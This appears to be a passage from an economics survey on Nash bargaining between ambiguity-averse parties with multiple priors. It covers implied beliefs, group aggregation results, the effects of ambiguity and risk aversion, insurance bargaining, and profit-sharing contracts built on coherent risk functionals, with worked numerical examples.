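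The implied weights are 1/g₁ and 1/g₂, and the implied beliefs are p₁ and p₂. Two expected-utility maximizers with these beliefs and the same disagreement values would have the same Nash solution, x. Multiplying each party's utility by its weight rescales it so that the party's gain is 1. Both the weights and the beliefs can usually be computed from the multipliers that a numerical solver returns, one for each corner of a prior set. Each multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if that corner's constraint were looser. A party's multipliers add up to its implied weight, and averaging the corners in proportion to them gives its implied belief.

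If Ann's priors for state 1 range from 0.6 to 0.8, Ben's range from 0.2 to 0.4, and neither has a fallback, the solution is (0.6, 0.6). The weights are equal, and the implied chances of state 1 are 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. With these beliefs, the weighted sum is largest when Ann gets everything in state 1 and Ben gets everything in state 2, which is the division they agree on.

If the prior sets overlap, the implied beliefs coincide. Suppose Ann's probability for state 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.6. The Nash agreement is an even split in both states. If the implied beliefs differed, giving the party who thought state 1 more likely a larger share in state 1 and a smaller share in state 2 would raise the weighted sum. The implied beliefs must therefore be equal, and they can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. With linear utility, every division of the whole unit gives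 the same weighted sum under such a belief, so the belief is consistent with the even split but does not determine it.

Neither party holds its implied belief. Ann's implied belief gives state 1 a chance of 0.6, but she would use 0.8 to evaluate the other side of the same bet. Her implied belief can therefore change even if her prior set does not. In the earlier case with the sure fallback of 0.4, the implied weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 and the implied beliefs are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose Ann also owns a ticket that pays 2 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, whether or not she reaches an agreement with Ben.

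| | Without the ticket | With the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's share in state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann's share in state 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gains of Ann and Ben | (0.3, 0.45) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Ratio of implied weights | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Ann's implied chance of state 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ben's implied chance of state 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the ticket, Ann is better off in state 2 than in state 1 under any agreement, so her worst case becomes a 0.8 chance of state 1. Income in state 1 is now worth more to her and income in state 2 less, so she gives up her remaining share in state 2. The ticket would not change the agreement reached by an expected-utility maximizer with linear utility, because it adds the same amount to the value of every agreement and of disagreement. So no fixed pair of beliefs can explain both agreements.

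Driesen and colleagues point out that a party with a capacity applies the same weights to all acts that rank the states in the same order, so within that group it behaves as if it had a single probability distribution. The ticket matters because it reverses Ann's ranking.

### Can the group have preferences of its own?

A sum with fixed weights would give the group a preference over all agreements, not just the one it signs. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the group and its members all maximize expected utility with known probabilities, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group must use such a sum. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked what happens when members are not neutral toward uncertainty.

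They assume that if every member strictly prefers one act to another, so does the group. They also assume that each member strictly prefers some act to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two. Parties who can discard part of a good meet this condition, because Ann's share can rise while Ben's stays the same. The group's value must again be a weighted sum of its members' values. But if the group must also follow the maxmin rule, two members can both have positive weight only if neither is averse to ambiguity about the event in question. Otherwise, one member is a dictator. This is true even if all members have the same prior set.

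An example adapted from the paper shows why. Contract X from the earlier coin-toss example gives an item to Ann in state 1 and to Ben in state 2, and is worth only 0.3 to each of them. If each has a weight of 1/2, the group assigns 0.5 to Ann getting the item for certain and 0.5 to Ben getting it for certain. A maxmin group would therefore value the contract at 0.5, since it gets 0.5 in either state. Ann and Ben would both prefer a lottery that gives each of them a known 40% chance of the item and leaves a 20% chance that nobody gets it. The group values this lottery at 0.4, so it would choose the contract against both members' wishes.

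Gajdos and colleagues show that a group can rank acts by a weighted sum of its members' maxmin values if it does not have to satisfy a weak form of the sure-thing principle. The group may then rank one act below another that is worse in every state. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.3 for the contract and 0.4 for the lottery, although the contract is worth more to the group in either state. The sum that the Nash agreement maximizes can also rank acts this way. This is a serious defect for a government that has to justify its choices, but less so for two firms, which need only a contract that both will sign.

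Some economists have responded to such impossibility results by weakening the unanimity condition. For expected-utility maximizers, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to respect unanimity only where its members' beliefs agree. This does not remove the impossibility for maxmin agents, because Gajdos and colleagues' theorem holds even when the agents have identical prior sets. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) use a still weaker condition, which applies only along sequences of acts whose probabilities the members get closer and closer to agreeing on. It makes the group's welfare function a weighted sum of the members' utilities but implies no relationship between the members' beliefs and the group's.

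The impossibility also depends on members wanting different things. A decision maker who consults experts about global warming can ask them all to use her own utility function, which leaves only their beliefs to combine. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) studies this problem when the experts and the decision maker all use the maxmin rule. In its solution, the decision maker values an act by the lowest weighted average of the experts' values over a set of possible weightings. This is equivalent to adopting a prior set that contains every average of the experts' distributions under those weightings. She adds no caution of her own if the set has a single weighting, while if it has every weighting, each act gets the value assigned by the expert most pessimistic about it.

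Unanimity alone does not lead to this rule in their setting. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of state 1 is at least 1/2, and another thinks it is at most 1/2. A decision maker who accepts only what both consider possible will be certain that it is exactly 1/2. She never goes against a unanimous preference, but Crès and colleagues find her confidence "poorly justified", since both experts are unsure. They exclude such cases with a stronger axiom, which says that if every expert values an act at least as highly as some fixed average of the values of other acts, the decision maker must too. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, reaches the same rule with ordinary unanimity by requiring one method to work for every combination of expert opinions and to use only the experts' values for the act in question.

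As in the example, when Ann's and Ben's prior sets overlap, their common implied belief lies in the intersection. If the sets share only one distribution, that belief is as precise as the decision maker's 1/2. It would be a mistake to read the implied belief as the group's best estimate of the odds.

In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016), only society has multiple priors and follows the maxmin rule. Each member maximizes expected utility with their own utility function and probability distribution. Two conditions related to Pareto optimality hold exactly when society's utility function is an average of the members' utility functions and its prior set contains only averages of their distributions. The probabilities society considers for any event therefore stay within the range of its members' probabilities.

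If Ann is sure the probability is 0.6 and Ben is sure it is 0.4, such a society with equal weights is indifferent between their bet and an even split, because average utility is 0.5 in both states under either arrangement. Ann and Ben both prefer the bet, each valuing it at 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the split. Alon and Gayer's conditions must therefore allow society to disregard some unanimous preferences. Society under these conditions does not count the imaginary gain from the bet, whereas the Nash solution does.

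### A definition without utilities

The product of two people's utility gains has no obvious meaning in ordinary negotiations. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, define the solution by the risks the parties would take. Let *pz* denote the lottery that gives agreement *z* with probability *p* and disagreement otherwise. An agreement *y* is a Nash solution if, for every alternative *x* and every probability *p*, whenever one party prefers *px* to *y* for certain, the other finds *py* at least as good as *x* for certain. This means that if one party would risk disagreement to get *x*, the other would take the same risk to keep *y* instead of accepting *x*.

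In the earlier division of $100, where Ben's utility is the square root of his money, the solution gives Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33. If Ben holds out for an even split, which would raise his utility from 5.77 to 7.07, he would accept a risk of breakdown of up to about 18%. Ann would accept up to 25% to keep $66.67 instead of $50, so she can resist. If Ann demands $80, she would accept a risk of up to about 17%, but Ben would accept up to about 23% to keep his $33.33, so he can resist.

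Under expected utility, this definition is equivalent to Nash's. With the utility of disagreement set to zero, party 1 would take the risk for x whenever p is above u₁(y)/u₁(x), and party 2 can resist as long as p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y). Party 2 can therefore resist every such threat exactly when the first ratio is at least the second, that is, when u₁(y)u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)u₂(x). Rubinstein and colleagues characterize their solution with revised versions of the Pareto, symmetry and independence axioms, and extend it to a family of preferences that violate expected utility.

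For maxmin agents, the extension gives nothing new when all the odds are known, because the agents then rank agreements by expected utility. The same is true when the agreements are ambiguous but disagreement has a known utility, such as zero, and the risk of breakdown has known odds. A chance p of an agreement then multiplies its worst-case value by p, whether the risk resolves before or after the state. The argument with the two ratios still works with V in place of expected utility, and it again gives the product of worst-case gains.

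Volij (2002), in *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility*, found a similar equivalence in a game where the parties take turns making offers and the talks may break down for outside reasons. In this game, dynamically consistent players who violate expected utility cannot be distinguished by their behavior from expected-utility maximizers.

The definition does give different results if disagreement is ambiguous. Suppose an agreement pays Ann 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, a breakdown pays her 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, and her probability for state 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The agreement and the breakdown are each worth 0.3 to her. If there is a 50% risk of breakdown, resolved after the state, she has an even chance of getting 1 in each state, which is worth 0.5. Ann would welcome this risk even if she had nothing to gain from a better offer, so her willingness to take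 it no longer measures how much she wants a better offer.

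## Whether ambiguity aversion helps or hurts a bargainer

A union that fears the worst about next year's economy might accept low wages to avoid a strike of unknown length. It might also refuse any contract that pays badly in a recession. To find out which effect is stronger, one has to make a party more ambiguity-averse without changing its other preferences. For a maxmin agent, this means enlarging the set of priors while keeping the utility function fixed.

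Driesen and colleagues call one agent more ambiguity-averse than another if, whenever the first finds an act at least as good as some sure share, the second does too. They show that if both agents have convex capacities and the same utility function, this holds exactly when the first agent's core contains the second's.

More generally, one maxmin agent is more ambiguity averse than another exactly when its prior set contains the other's. Enlarging the set can lower an act's minimum expected utility but never raise it. Conversely, if the more averse agent's set lacked some distribution p from the other's set, a plane would separate p from it and define an act that the more averse agent valued more highly than the other did, which is a contradiction. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) extends the link between larger sets and greater ambiguity aversion to a much wider class of preferences, which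 includes maxmin expected utility as a very special case.

A larger prior set can mean that an agent has less information or treats the same information more cautiously. The maxmin rule does not distinguish between the two, so the results below apply to both.

### Why opponents lose under a monotonic solution

Enlarging Ann's prior set lowers her value for some acts and raises it for none, while her value for shares she is certain to receive doesn't change. The feasible set therefore shrinks or stays the same. Under a monotonic solution, no opponent can gain from this change, as Driesen and colleagues show in their first theorem.

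By their second theorem, if Ann becomes more ambiguity-averse, she will like her new agreement at least as much as the old one, which she would have reached when less averse. The theorem assumes that the solution never picks a point that everyone could improve on, and that every state matters to every party. Suppose the more averse Ann preferred the old agreement. That agreement is still possible, and her opponents like it at least as much as the new one. Ann could then give them a little of her extra share, making everyone better off than under the new agreement, which contradicts the first assumption.

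In the earlier bet, Ann is sure the chance of state 1 is 0.6, and Ben is sure it is 0.4. The table shows what happens under the egalitarian solution as Ann's prior set widens. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same results because each party's highest possible utility is 1.

| Ann's chance of state 1 | Ann's shares in states 1 and 2 | Value to each party | Original agreement, by Ann's new prior set | New agreement, by Ann's original belief |
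|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | 1 and 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the original bet is worth only 0.45 to Ann, so Ben has to add a share in state 2. This makes Ann better off even by her original belief. In the third row, her range includes Ben's belief, so they no longer bet. Ben loses 0.1. The cautious Ann prefers the even split to the bet, but under her original belief she would have preferred the bet. The second theorem therefore does not imply that becoming more cautious is good for Ann. Her value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but this does not show that becoming more cautious is bad for her, because the two numbers are based on different preferences. Driesen and colleagues call such comparisons meaningless.

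Ann's caution hurts Ben only because it rules out a bet they would otherwise have made. If both had started with the same precise belief, widening Ann's set around it would have changed nothing. If she had instead moved from that shared belief to a different precise one, the feasible set would have grown, and Ben could only have gained under a monotonic solution.

Greater risk aversion has the opposite effect. Driesen and colleagues represent it by a concave transformation of the utility function, keeping the utility of nothing at 0 and of the whole unit at 1. The new function is never lower than the old one, so the feasible set grows and no opponent loses. A more risk-averse party gets most of its possible satisfaction from a small share, so its opponents concede less. Judged by its original utility function, the party also prefers the agreement it would reach if it were less risk-averse.

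The result for risk aversion assumes that the whole unit has a utility of 1 under both utility functions. This assumption matters for the egalitarian solution but not for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the same division however utilities are scaled. Comparisons of ambiguity aversion don't need the assumption, because the utility function stays the same.

### How the Nash solution can reward the opponent

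The Nash solution is not monotonic, and Driesen and colleagues give a three-state example in which both theorems fail for it. The capacities printed in their paper are not convex, because party 1's capacity is 1/2 for each of states 2 and 3 but only 3/4 for the two together. The following prior sets avoid this problem and produce the same feasible sets and figures.

Two parties with linear utility bargain over how to divide one unit in each of three states, and get nothing if they disagree. At first, each has a single probability distribution over the states, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for party 1 and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for party 2. Party 1 thinks state 3 is twice as likely as party 2 does, party 2 thinks state 1 is twice as likely as party 1 does, and they agree about state 2. An efficient agreement therefore gives party 1 a share in state 2 only if party 1 gets the whole unit in state 3, and a share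 in state 1 only if party 1 gets the whole unit in both other states.

1. If party 1 gets the unit in state 3 only, the values are (1/2, 3/4). If it also gets the unit in state 2, they are (3/4, 1/2). Together with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), these are the corners of the feasible set.
2. Between (1/2, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/2), the values add up to 5/4, so their product is highest at (5/8, 5/8). The parties split the unit equally in state 2.
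3. Party 1 now becomes less sure about states 1 and 2. It still gives state 3 a chance of exactly 1/2, but its chance of state 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/8, which leaves between 1/8 and 1/4 for state 2.
4. The unit in state 3 is still worth 1/2 to party 1, but adding the unit in state 2 raises its value by only 1/8. The old corner (3/4, 1/2) becomes (5/8, 1/2), which lies below the line from (1/2, 3/4) to (1, 0).
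5. That line is the new frontier. Party 1's prior set includes (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), and under this distribution no division makes 1.5u₁ + u₂ greater than 1.5.
6. On the line, the product is 1.5u₁(1 − u₁), which is highest at u₁ = 1/2. Moving from there towards (0, 1) also lowers the product, so the Nash solution is (1/2, 3/4).

Party 2's value rises from 5/8 to 3/4. Party 1 now gets only the unit in state 3, which it values at 1/2. It would prefer the old agreement, reached when it was less cautious, because it now values that agreement at 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16.

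Before the change, party 2 could raise party 1's value by giving it a share in state 2, losing as much as party 1 gained. Now party 2 loses least by giving party 1 equal shares in states 1 and 2, which hedge each other, but it still loses 1.5 times what party 1 gains. At (1/2, 3/4), party 2's gain over disagreement is already 1.5 times party 1's, so a further transfer would not raise the product of their gains.

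With two states and linear utility, the opponent cannot gain in this way. Driesen and colleagues show that ambiguity-averse parties can then benefit from party 1 betting on state 1 or from party 1 betting on state 2, but not both. If both bets beat a fixed division, the two parties' capacities for the two states would add up to more than 2, so at least one party's would add up to more than 1 and would not be convex.

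The feasible set therefore has at most one corner, (a, b), beyond the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Party 1's caution lowers a but not b. If a and b are both at least 1/2, the Nash solution is the corner, and party 2 gets b. If a falls below 1/2, party 2 gets b/(2(1 − a)), which decreases as a decreases. If b is below 1/2, party 2 gets 1/2 whatever the value of a. In the three-state example, one of two corners disappears, and the solution moves to the other.

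### Ambiguous agreements and ambiguous fallbacks

The disagreement point in these theorems is fixed and certain, so ambiguity can affect only the agreement. In the lawsuit, where only the trial was ambiguous, the same caution lowered party 1's settlement from 0.5 to 0.42.

Suppose instead that party 1 takes over an asset that will be worth either 1 or 0 and pays party 2 a fixed price t. Both get nothing if they disagree, and utility equals money. If party 1 is sure the asset has a 50% chance of being worth 1, the expected gains are 0.5 − t and t, and the Nash solution sets t at 0.25. If party 1's prior set widens to between 0.3 and 0.7, its worst-case expected gain becomes 0.3 − t and the price falls to 0.15. With the wider set, party 1 values the new agreement at 0.15 and the old one at 0.05. It would also have preferred the lower price under its original 50% belief.

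In this example, the price is half the difference between the asset's value to party 1 and the value party 1 places on disagreement. A wider prior set lowers the price if it reduces the asset's value more than the disagreement value, and raises the price if it reduces the disagreement value more. Ambiguity aversion can therefore help or hurt party 1, depending on which value the ambiguity affects more.

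This rule assumes the parties can pay each other sure amounts of money. In the three-state example, the ambiguity was also in the agreement, but the parties could only divide a unit within each state, and the Nash solution moved in the opponent's favor.

Caution about an agreement can also prevent it. If party 2 could sell the asset elsewhere for 0.4, the original price would be 0.45, but a buyer who values the asset at 0.3 would not buy it. In a model of price negotiation with multiple priors, *Ambiguity aversion in buyer seller relationships* finds that more ambiguity aversion raises the threshold at which the seller commits. Greater ambiguity aversion can improve or worsen the buyer's prospects unless the model includes bargaining power and the parties' positions in a network.

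### Insurance

An insurance contract gives one party a certain outcome if the two sides agree and leaves that party's outcome uncertain if they don't. *Insurance bargaining under ambiguity* (Huang, Huang and Tzeng, 2013) studies a client who may suffer a loss L but does not know its probability. The client and a neutral insurer negotiate a premium and an amount of coverage between 0 and L.

Huang and colleagues model the client with "smooth" ambiguity preferences instead of the maxmin rule. The client has a distribution over the possible probabilities of a loss, calculates its expected utility under each one, applies a concave function φ to the results, and averages them. A more concave φ means more ambiguity aversion, while a more spread-out distribution with the same average means more ambiguity. The model can therefore separate the client's attitude to ambiguity from its information, which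 a set of priors cannot do. The insurer is neutral toward both risk and ambiguity and uses the average probability of a loss.

In the cooperative version, the parties use the Nash solution with weights for bargaining power. They agree on full coverage whatever the weights, because bearing the uncertainty does not make the insurer worse off. Ambiguity raises the premium, which increases with both the client's ambiguity aversion and the amount of ambiguity. Full coverage removes all the client's uncertainty, so greater ambiguity aversion makes being uninsured look worse to the client without changing the value of being insured.

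In the sequential version, the insurer makes the first offer. If the client refuses, a loss may occur before the next round, which ends the game with the client uninsured. If no loss occurs, the client makes the next offer, and they keep alternating. Neither discounts the future, but the danger of a loss gives them a reason not to wait. The insurer's first offer leaves the client indifferent between accepting and waiting, and the client accepts. Coverage is again full, and the premium responds to ambiguity in the same way. Huang and colleagues note that this outcome resembles the cooperative solution in which the insurer has all the bargaining power and the client gets only what it could get by refusing the first offer.

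In an invented example, a maxmin client faces a possible loss of 100, utility equals money, and the insurer puts the chance of the loss at 0.2. The client either agrees or thinks the chance is between 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Client sure of 0.2 | Client's range 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, equal bargaining power | 20 | 25 |
| Sequential, insurer offers first | 64.4 | 74.5 |

In the cooperative game, the cautious client values being uninsured at −30, so the premium is halfway between 20 and 30. In the sequential game, let P₁ be the insurer's offer and P₂ the client's offer in the next round. The client offers just enough to stop the insurer from waiting, so P₂ − 20 = 0.8(P₁ − 20). Let q be the client's probability of a loss. The client is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the first offer when P₁ = (1 − q)P₂ + 100q. Setting q to 0.2 and 0.3 gives the two figures in the table.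 They are high because a client who never agrees will eventually suffer the loss, so refusing is much worse than going uninsured once.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real insurers may also be averse to ambiguity. If the insurer in the cooperative example thinks the chance of a loss is between 0.15 and 0.25, coverage costs it 25 in the worst case, and the premium rises from 25 to 27.5. Caution on either side raises the premium, because the client faces uncertainty if it goes without insurance, and the insurer faces uncertainty if it provides it. But if the insurer's range is as wide as the client's, insurance costs the insurer as much as it is worth to the client, and neither gains from a contract.

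### The older finding about risk aversion

Economists studied the same question for risk aversion much earlier. In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that when two parties divide a riskless good, making one more risk-averse benefits the other under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. This is why Ben got only $33.33 of the $100 when his utility was the square root of his money. Kihlstrom and Roth found in 1982 that more risk-averse clients also pay higher premiums to a risk-neutral insurer.

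In these cases, agreement removes the risk, so the risk-averse party has only disagreement to fear. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that for any bargainer there is another who gets a better deal against every opponent, despite being more averse to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad. The result of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler therefore requires the more risk-averse party to be more averse to these gambles too.

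Risk aversion can help a party when an agreement could leave it worse off than disagreement, because the opponent must then offer better terms to make up for the risk (Roth and Rothblum 1982, *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*). The buyer of the uncertain asset is in this position, since it may pay for something worthless.

The table compares the Nash price for this asset with the price for one certain to be worth 0.5. The risk-averse buyer assigns even odds to the uncertain asset's outcomes and has utility 1 − e^(−2x), where x is its gain in money. The seller is neutral throughout.

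| Buyer | Asset worth 0.5 for certain | Asset worth 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk-averse | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity-averse, range 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Risk aversion raises the price of the certain asset and lowers that of the uncertain one. In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues separate two effects of risk aversion for a family of utility functions. It reduces a party's bargaining power, which helps the opponent, and it changes the size of the surplus. Here, the uncertain asset is worth as much to the risk-averse buyer as a sure 0.283. The price would be half of that, 0.142, but the buyer's weaker bargaining position raises it to 0.151. Ambiguity aversion affects only the size of the surplus in this example, because it leaves the buyer's utility for sure amounts unchanged.

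Li and colleagues apply their analysis to a firm that negotiates an incentive contract with a manager. The manager's pay has to depend on uncertain results, so incentives cost more when the manager is more risk-averse. This hurts a firm that has all the bargaining power. A firm that has to bargain can gain from a more risk-averse manager if the results are predictable enough, because the manager's weaker bargaining position then outweighs the smaller surplus.

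When the insurer is risk-averse too, the amount of coverage also changes. Boonen and Chi (2025), in *Asymmetric Nash insurance bargaining between risk-averse parties*, study contracts that cover a fixed proportion of any loss. They find conditions under which a more risk-averse client buys more coverage and pays a higher premium. In their simplest case, where both parties' risk aversion is independent of their wealth and there are no administrative costs, a client twice as risk-averse as the insurer insures two-thirds of the loss.

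According to White's *Prudence in Bargaining*, a risk-averse player typically receives more when its payoff from agreement becomes risky, because the risk makes it bargain more patiently. People save more for a similar reason when their future income is uncertain. If the player's risk aversion falls with wealth, the gain can be large enough to leave it better off with a risky payoff than with a certain one.

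Some exceptions arise even when no outcome is worse than disagreement. In a two-state example by Driesen and colleagues, the parties maximize expected utility but have different beliefs. The Nash solution gives party 1 the whole unit in state 1 and party 2 the whole unit in state 2. If party 1 becomes more risk-averse, it also gets a sixth of the unit in state 2, and party 2's utility falls from 3/4 to 5/8. Party 1 would have preferred this agreement even with its original, less risk-averse utility function.

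Other exceptions come from models of how the parties negotiate. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff when two players take turns making offers, even if both have full information and maximize expected utility. In a model with incomplete information, Osborne finds that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

Part of the difficulty is that expected utility uses one function for both a party's attitude to risk and how quickly extra money loses value to it. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, separate the two using Menahem Yaari's theory, in which utility is linear in money and risk aversion comes from how an agent weights probabilities. If both parties are risk-averse, they agree on a sure division of the money, and changing their risk aversion does not affect the Nash solution.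 If both are risk-loving, they agree on a lottery, and a party that becomes less fond of risk gains while the other loses. Ambiguity aversion likewise did not affect the price of the certain asset but lowered the price of the uncertain one.

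## Dividing an uncertain profit with side payments

When two firms divide a profit that is small compared with their other business, their utility may be roughly linear in money. If it is exactly linear and the firms can pay each other, a sure payment of 1 lowers the payer's worst-case value by 1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The Pareto frontier is therefore a straight line, u₁ + u₂ = z, where z is the largest total value any contract can produce. As Ghossoub and Zhu (2024) show in *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities*, the Pareto optimal agreements are then the ones that maximize the unweighted sum of the firms' values. The firms can first find such a contract, then divide its value with a fixed payment.

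### Coherent functionals and prior sets

Most of the theory for this case comes from finance and operations research, where the maxmin rule has another name. An acceptability functional, A, gives the sure amount that a party finds as good as an uncertain profit. It is *coherent* if it has four properties, for any profits X and Y:

- Monotonicity. If X never pays less than Y, then A(X) ≥ A(Y).
- Positive homogeneity. Multiplying a profit by a factor of zero or more multiplies its value by the same factor.
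- Superadditivity. A(X + Y) ≥ A(X) + A(Y), so combining two profits never reduces their total value.
- Translation invariance. A(X + c) = A(X) + c for any sure amount c.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) introduced four such properties for risk measures, which have the opposite sign from values. If a bank's position has a value of −5, the bank must add 5 in capital to make it acceptable.

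A worst-case expectation over a prior set has all four properties. With finitely many states, every coherent functional is also a worst-case expectation. Positive homogeneity and superadditivity make A the minimum of the linear functions that are never below it. Monotonicity ensures that these functions give no state a negative weight, and translation invariance makes their weights add up to 1, so each is an expectation under some probability distribution.

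In finance, the investor is usually assumed to know the true distribution, P, and the set instead reflects how much the investor dislikes risk. The standard example is Average Value at Risk, the average outcome over the worst share α of cases. Its prior set contains every distribution that makes no event more than 1/α times as likely as P does. Suppose a profit will be 10 or 4 with known even odds, and α is 5/7. The set then allows chances of the good outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, and the investor values the profit at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. A maxmin agent who knows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 values the profit the same way. *Spectral measures of risk* describes a way to translate any rational investor's risk aversion into a coherent measure and back.

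The two agents differ on a fair coin toss that pays 10 or 4. The maxmin agent values it at 7 because it knows the odds, while the investor still values it at 5.8. Results that use only the four properties hold under either reading, but those that also assume a known P may fail for ambiguity-averse parties.

### The largest total value

Let M be the profit, and let a contract give the parties X₁ and X₂, where X₁ + X₂ = M in every state. We can derive the largest total in three steps.

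1. For any distribution q in both prior sets, each party's value is at most its expected payment under q. The total therefore cannot exceed the lowest expected profit, E_q[M], over the intersection of the sets.
2. The total value of a contract is the minimum of E_p₁[X₁] + E_p₂[X₂] over p₁ in C₁ and p₂ in C₂. By the minimax theorem, the best contract gives the same total as if the parties could choose their contract after learning p₁ and p₂, with p₁ and p₂ selected to make that total as small as possible.
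3. If p₁ and p₂ differ, the parties can make the sum as large as they like by betting enough. The minimum must therefore have p₁ = p₂ = q, and then every contract has a total of E_q[M].

So z is the lowest expected profit over the distributions that both parties consider possible. The same argument works for any number of parties. If the prior sets have finitely many corners, some contract reaches z exactly.

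In an invented example, the profit is 10 in a good state and 4 in a bad one. Party 1 puts the chance of the good state between 0.3 and 0.7, and party 2 puts it between 0.5 and 0.9. Their ranges overlap from 0.5 to 0.7, and the lowest chance in the overlap gives z = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

| Contract | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half the profit | 2.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
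| Party 1 gets 3.5, party 2 the rest | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Party 2 gets 3.5, party 1 the rest | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

An extra unit in the good state is worth 0.3 to party 1 and 0.5 to party 2, as long as both receive more in that state than in the bad one. Party 2 should therefore bear all the uncertainty, even though the two ranges are equally wide. If disagreement is worth 2 to each party, the surplus is 3, and the Nash solution gives each party a value of 3.5. Party 1 receives 3.5 in both states, while party 2 receives 6.5 in the good state and 0.5 in the bad one.

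### When the prior sets do not overlap

If the parties have no distribution in common, z is infinite. Suppose party 1 puts the probability of the good state between 0.3 and 0.5, and party 2 puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. Party 1 could pay 0.45 to party 2 in the good state and receive 0.55 in the bad one. Each expects to gain at least 0.05, and multiplying the stakes by 1,000 multiplies both gains by 1,000. For any contract, there is a larger bet that both prefer, so there is no Pareto optimal agreement and no Nash solution.

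This could not happen when the parties divided a good, because no share could fall below zero. Here too, a solution exists if the same limit applies, so that neither party can pay out more than the project earns. The best contract then gives party 2 all 10 in the good state and party 1 all 4 in the bad state, for a total value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.

In *Overlapping risk adjusted sets of priors and the existence of efficient allocations*, Dana and Le Van study a wider class of preferences and place no limit on bets. Efficient allocations exist if the parties' sets of priors, adjusted for risk aversion, have overlapping interiors. Greater aversion to risk or uncertainty makes this overlap more likely.

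### Options on the profit

With more than two possible profits, the best contract may divide the uncertainty between the parties. Suppose the profit is 4, 7 or 10. Party 1 thinks the chance of at least 7 is no lower than 0.8 and the chance of 10 is no lower than 0.2. Party 2's lower limits are 0.6 and 0.4. Each would value the whole project at 7. The distributions both consider possible satisfy the stricter limits, 0.8 and 0.4, so z = 4 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 7.6. To reach this total, party 1 takes the part of the profit between 4 and 7, and party 2 takes any profit above 7, which makes party 2's share a call option.

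Gutjahr, Kovacevic and Wozabal (2023), in *Risk-Averse Bargaining in a Stochastic Optimization Context*, show that fixed payments and options are enough when every party uses a *distortion functional*, a weighted average of Average Values at Risk at different levels. Each further euro of profit goes to the party that puts the highest value on a bet that the profit will reach that euro. Finitely many options are enough if the profit has finitely many possible values or each functional averages finitely many levels.

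Gutjahr and colleagues also state that, for all coherent functionals, no party's payment under an optimal contract falls when another's rises. Their argument works only if each party's value depends solely on the distribution of its payment under a known P. Suppose a drug may win approval in Europe only, in America only, or in neither, and approval in either place yields a profit of 10. Firm 1 knows only that the chance of approval in Europe is at least 0.4, and firm 2 knows only that the chance in America is at least 0.4. Any distribution consistent with what both firms know puts the chance of a profit at 0.8 or more, so z is 8. The firms can reach 8 if firm 1 takes the European profit and firm 2 the American profit, so that one firm gets nothing whenever the other gets 10. Contracts that depend only on the total profit are worth at most 4 in total, because each firm is sure of only a 0.4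 chance of any profit. Ambiguity-averse parties may therefore need contracts whose payments depend on where the profit comes from.

The paper also claims that giving each party a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the profit can be optimal only if one party's prior set lies inside all the others. The example with profits of 10 and 4 is an exception. Neither range contains the other, yet the best contract gives party 1 a fixed sum and party 2 the rest. With only two possible profits, one party always has the highest lower limit for the good state, and that party can take all the uncertainty. The claim holds in the example with profits of 4, 7 and 10, where such contracts are worth at most 7.

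### An axiom about splitting up

Gutjahr and colleagues use these functionals to build a bargaining theory. The project goes ahead only if every party joins. Without an agreement, party i earns an uncertain amount Rᵢ, which it values at vᵢ = Aᵢ(Rᵢ), assumed to be positive. The parties sign a contract before they know the outcome.

Two of the axioms are Pareto optimality and symmetry, as in Nash's theory. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is unnecessary because the frontier is straight. The third axiom, strategy-proofness, replaces invariance to rescaling. It requires that if one party splits into several equal parts that share its fallback equally, the parts together get what the original party would have got, and no other party's value changes.

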